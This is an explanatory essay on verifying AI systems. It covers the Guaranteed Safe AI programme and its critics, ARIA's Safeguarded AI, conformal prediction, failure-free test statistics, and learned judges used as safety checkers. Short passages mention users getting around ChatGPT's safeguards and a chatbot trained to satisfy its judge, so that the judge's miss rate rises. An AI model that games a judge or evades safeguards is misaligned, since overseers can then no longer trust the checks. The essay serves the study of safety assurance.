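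The specification left out the daily total, an omission that is easy to fix once somebody notices it. The checker can keep a running total for the last 24 hours, in fractions, and reject any proposal that would take it above 12 millilitres.

The repaired checker can still accept a harmful dose if the world differs from the model behind the specification. The limit of 12 millilitres assumes a certain concentration. If a pharmacist fills the syringe with a solution twice as strong, the patient can receive twice the safe daily dose while every check passes. Rereading the specification would not reveal the error, because the limit is correct for the concentration it assumes. Someone has to compare the model with the actual syringe or patient, for example by scanning the syringe's label or testing the patient's blood.

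Other properties cannot go into a specification, because nobody knows how to define them in terms of the data a checker receives.

### Is there a pedestrian in the image?

A colour photograph with a million pixels is stored as a list of three million numbers. "This image contains a pedestrian" is clearly true of some lists and clearly false of others, but nobody has a formula that separates them. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a reflection in a shop window or a shoe visible behind a parked van. A network verifier does not help, because it also needs a specification. It can prove that slightly brightening an image never changes the network's answer, but that answer may be wrong for both images.

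An exact program that uses a neural network's output can produce wrong results when the network makes a mistake. Kong and colleagues describe NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits of a Sudoku from images and an exact solver fills in the rest. Every completed grid obeys the rules and matches the digits that the network read. If the network reads a 7 as a 1, the solver either reports that no solution exists, which at least reveals a problem, or returns a valid solution to a different puzzle.

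Engineers can sometimes avoid defining what the network should detect by specifying what the whole system should do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that safety can be formalised for a self-driving car even when correct object detection cannot. "The car never touches a person" is a statement about positions and speeds, so it can be used in a proof. But the proof also needs a model of how the network's output relates to the real positions, and engineers have to build that model from data.

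### Guaranteed safe AI

Their paper sets out a general programme for AI safety. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
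- The verifier provides a proof certificate, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The specification should reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

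| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
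| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proven bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The world model can express uncertainty by assigning probabilities to possibilities or just by listing them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second method for human behaviour. A car's world model then doesn't have to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. It includes both possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe either way, which makes the car more cautious.

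Dalrymple and colleagues justify this effort by arguing that testing cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

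### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replies to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says the two most substantial critiques came from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but this proved nothing about the physical process of landing. Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, a program would have to simulate a whole human body, starting from measurements that nobody can make. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine, users would still have to establish that their physical machine matches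 the one described in the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality accurately enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is true and the equipment is safe below 50. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

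This answers the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do, but it covers only infection. A DNA sequence could pass the test and still encode a toxin, so the specification would again be incomplete. Steve Omohundro, another author of the position paper, proposes a simpler check in the discussion of Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. An exact checker can decide whether a sequence is on the list. The board would still have to answer the hard question of what is safe, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for its decision.

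Dickson also criticises advocates for promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé answers that the specification can itself contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that satisfies its specification in the model for n steps does so in reality with probability at least

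(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a safe hour with a probability of only about 96.5%. The model therefore has to be extremely reliable, and the formula doesn't show how to find ε. Ammann addresses this by relying on guarantees over short periods, with a run-time monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations no longer match the model.

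Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them true.

The two sides disagree more about the approach's overall promise than about its use in narrow systems. Ammann considers it suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally defined. One critic in the same discussion complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. The critic calls the proposal vaporware and asks for a demonstration.

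### What the British programme has delivered

The largest test so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple launched it and Ammann now directs it. The original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British research teams would work on such guarantees.

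The plan has since changed twice. ARIA first cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but the first round's projects will run to completion.

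According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. An earlier project has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. As of December 2026, ARIA has not reported any AI system in everyday use with a quantitative guarantee about a physical outcome. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main results may still be to come.

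The move towards cybersecurity partly supports Dickson, because software is where the world model is easiest to get right. A program's memory is already a system of symbols, and "never writes outside its own memory" has an exact definition. In an American defence programme called HACMS, formally verified software running on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, has already withstood determined attacks by testers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

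### Conformal prediction

No exact checker can certify a car camera network's answer "this is a pedestrian", so users have to rely on statistical evidence from the network's past performance. That evidence describes a population of cases, and it supports a conclusion about the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones. A certificate applies to one particular answer and remains valid however unusual the input is and whoever chose it.

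Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound with a guaranteed success rate. For an input X with the unknown true answer Y, it produces a set C(X) of possible answers such that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user accepts. The network can be of any kind and can even be bad, though a bad network leads to large sets. The guarantee assumes that the earlier cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that putting them in a different order would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

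Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. Engineers collect 99 images not used in training, measure the true distances with a laser, and sort the 99 absolute errors from smallest to largest. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the position of the error to use as (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of errors. For α = 5%, that is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres and the network estimates 43.5 metres for a new image, the interval runs from 42.3 to 44.7 metres.

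If the new error is exchangeable with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are sorted by size. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, in which case it is no larger than 1.2 metres.

The 95% is an average over all cases, so a system can achieve it while failing on every case of a rare but important kind. If only 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a system whose prediction set is always "empty road" is right for 99% of images and misses every pedestrian. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately on images with pedestrians, but they cannot calibrate separately for every possible situation. *Design-based conformal prediction* notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee the success rate for each exact input.

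The number of calibration cases, n, also limits the guarantee. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the error rate α has to be at least 1/(n + 1), because otherwise the prediction set contains every possible answer. With 99 calibration images, the lowest useful error rate is 1%. An error rate of one in a billion would take about a billion images.

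Exchangeability fails when conditions change. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls it a strong assumption because it excludes many changes that occur in practice, over time or between environments. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined predictions disrupted by COVID-19. In the tasks that failed catastrophically, the error distributions before and after the change were 0.68 to 0.96 apart, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) partly restored the success rate for image classifiers under a limited shift, but the sets became larger, which for a car means braking more often.

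### Three billion hours without a failure

The simplest evidence of safety is a long test without a failure. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

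p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. The same formula works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials. If a specification allows one fatal failure in a billion hours, 3/n has to equal 10⁻⁹, so the test has to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

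Dalrymple and colleagues remark that after a million miles without an intervention, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The formula gives an upper bound of three per million miles at 95% confidence. The bound of one per million has a confidence of only 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would drive a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

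Even this inference depends on conditions staying the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the test miles would then no longer represent real driving conditions. A new version of the network is a different system, so its failure-free record starts at zero. Simulation can supply billions of hours cheaply, but the result then depends on how well the simulator matches real driving conditions, which is the same problem as with the world model.

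### Independent sensors

Engineers can confirm a low failure rate with much less testing if they combine components that fail independently. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. By the 3/n rule, confirming each sensor's rate takes 3,000 encounters, while confirming the combined rate directly would take 3 million.

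The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters, that each sensor independently misses a tenth of pedestrians in the rain, and that neither misses any in dry weather. Each sensor still misses one pedestrian in a thousand overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 1% of encounters in heavy rain, or one in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate for fully independent sensors. Tests of each sensor alone could not reveal this, so engineers need joint tests in the conditions most likely to affect both. Two networks trained on the same images may also share blind spots in any weather. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian also brakes for the false alarms of both.

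### Learned judges

If a rule exists only in ordinary language, such as "never give a patient harmful advice", developers can use a second network to assess whether the first network's output follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this approach near the bottom of their scale for specifications because the interpretation of the rule depends on a black box.

The judge is a checker that is neither sound nor complete, so its usefulness depends on its error rates. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 100 of them harmful. A judge that catches 95% of the harmful answers and rejects 2% of the harmless ones lets through 5 harmful answers a day and rejects 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. To estimate these rates, the developers need answers labelled by people, who disagree about what counts as harmful.

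The judge's errors can be measured more reliably on Sudoku, because an exact checker can verify its decisions. AKOrN uses a score from its own network when choosing among its many attempts at a puzzle. In the results Kong and colleagues report, about a tenth of its grids for the harder puzzles were wrong. Some of these puzzles may have had no correct attempt to choose, so the judge's error rate may be lower, but users could not tell from its score which answers to distrust. AI agents also judge code by writing tests for it, and such tests missed most of the errors planted in Philipp's parser.

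These results do not predict how often a judge would miss harmful medical advice. The miss rate can also rise after it is measured if developers train the chatbot to satisfy the judge, as with any other checker. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. As with the sensors, using several judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. A learned judge therefore seems useful for reducing harm or for choosing which answers a person should review, but not as the only safeguard against a fatal mistake.

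### Exact conclusions from an uncertain perception

A system can use statistics for what it perceives and an exact check for everything that follows. The camera network's interval put the obstacle at least 42.3 metres away. At 20 m/s, the braking guard requires 42 metres for the car to hold its speed and 42.814 metres for it to accelerate, so it permits the car to hold its speed but not to accelerate. The exact check establishes that holding speed is safe if the obstacle is at least 42.3 metres away and the brakes work as modelled. Conformal prediction supplies a probability for the first condition. The chance that the guard permits a dangerous action is at most the chance of a wrong interval plus the chance of a wrong model.

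The same method works for labels. If the set for an object contains both "pedestrian" and "plastic bag", the guard permits only actions that are safe under either label.

An error rate of 5% per image is far too high for driving, because at ten images a second, up to 1,800 intervals an hour would be wrong on average. Lowering α for each image would require a great deal of data, so engineers can instead treat a whole approach to an obstacle as one case. They record 999 complete approaches, note the largest error in each, and use the 990th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next approach is exchangeable with the recorded ones, there is at least a 99% chance that every distance estimate in it is within that margin of the true distance. This is still far from meeting a target of one failure in a billion hours, but the engineers now know which part of the argument is weak.

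A single error margin is often wider than necessary for nearby objects, since errors tend to be larger for distant ones. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides the system's possible states into regions and gives each its own error bound. A verification tool then uses these bounds to calculate every state the system could reach. In a standard test problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the calculated sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that depend only on time. A later paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), searches automatically for a good division into regions. When the system might be in any of several regions, the calculation splits into branches. The method merges some of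 these branches, which saves time but makes the results less precise.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises earlier research that replaced the vision network with a simpler model for the proof. That research measured how well the simpler model matched the network, but had no guaranteed bound connecting real perception errors with safety. An exact proof about the simpler model could therefore establish little about the actual car.

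The guard can also invalidate the statistics. A wider margin makes the car brake earlier, so the camera sees obstacles from different distances and at different speeds than in the recorded approaches. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that changing the margins can void the guarantee in this way, and corrects for it by comparing the errors before and after the change under the same random events. For a single car, the engineers can choose the margin, then record new approaches with the guard on. If the largest error exceeds the margin in too many of these approaches, they have to widen the margin and record new approaches again.
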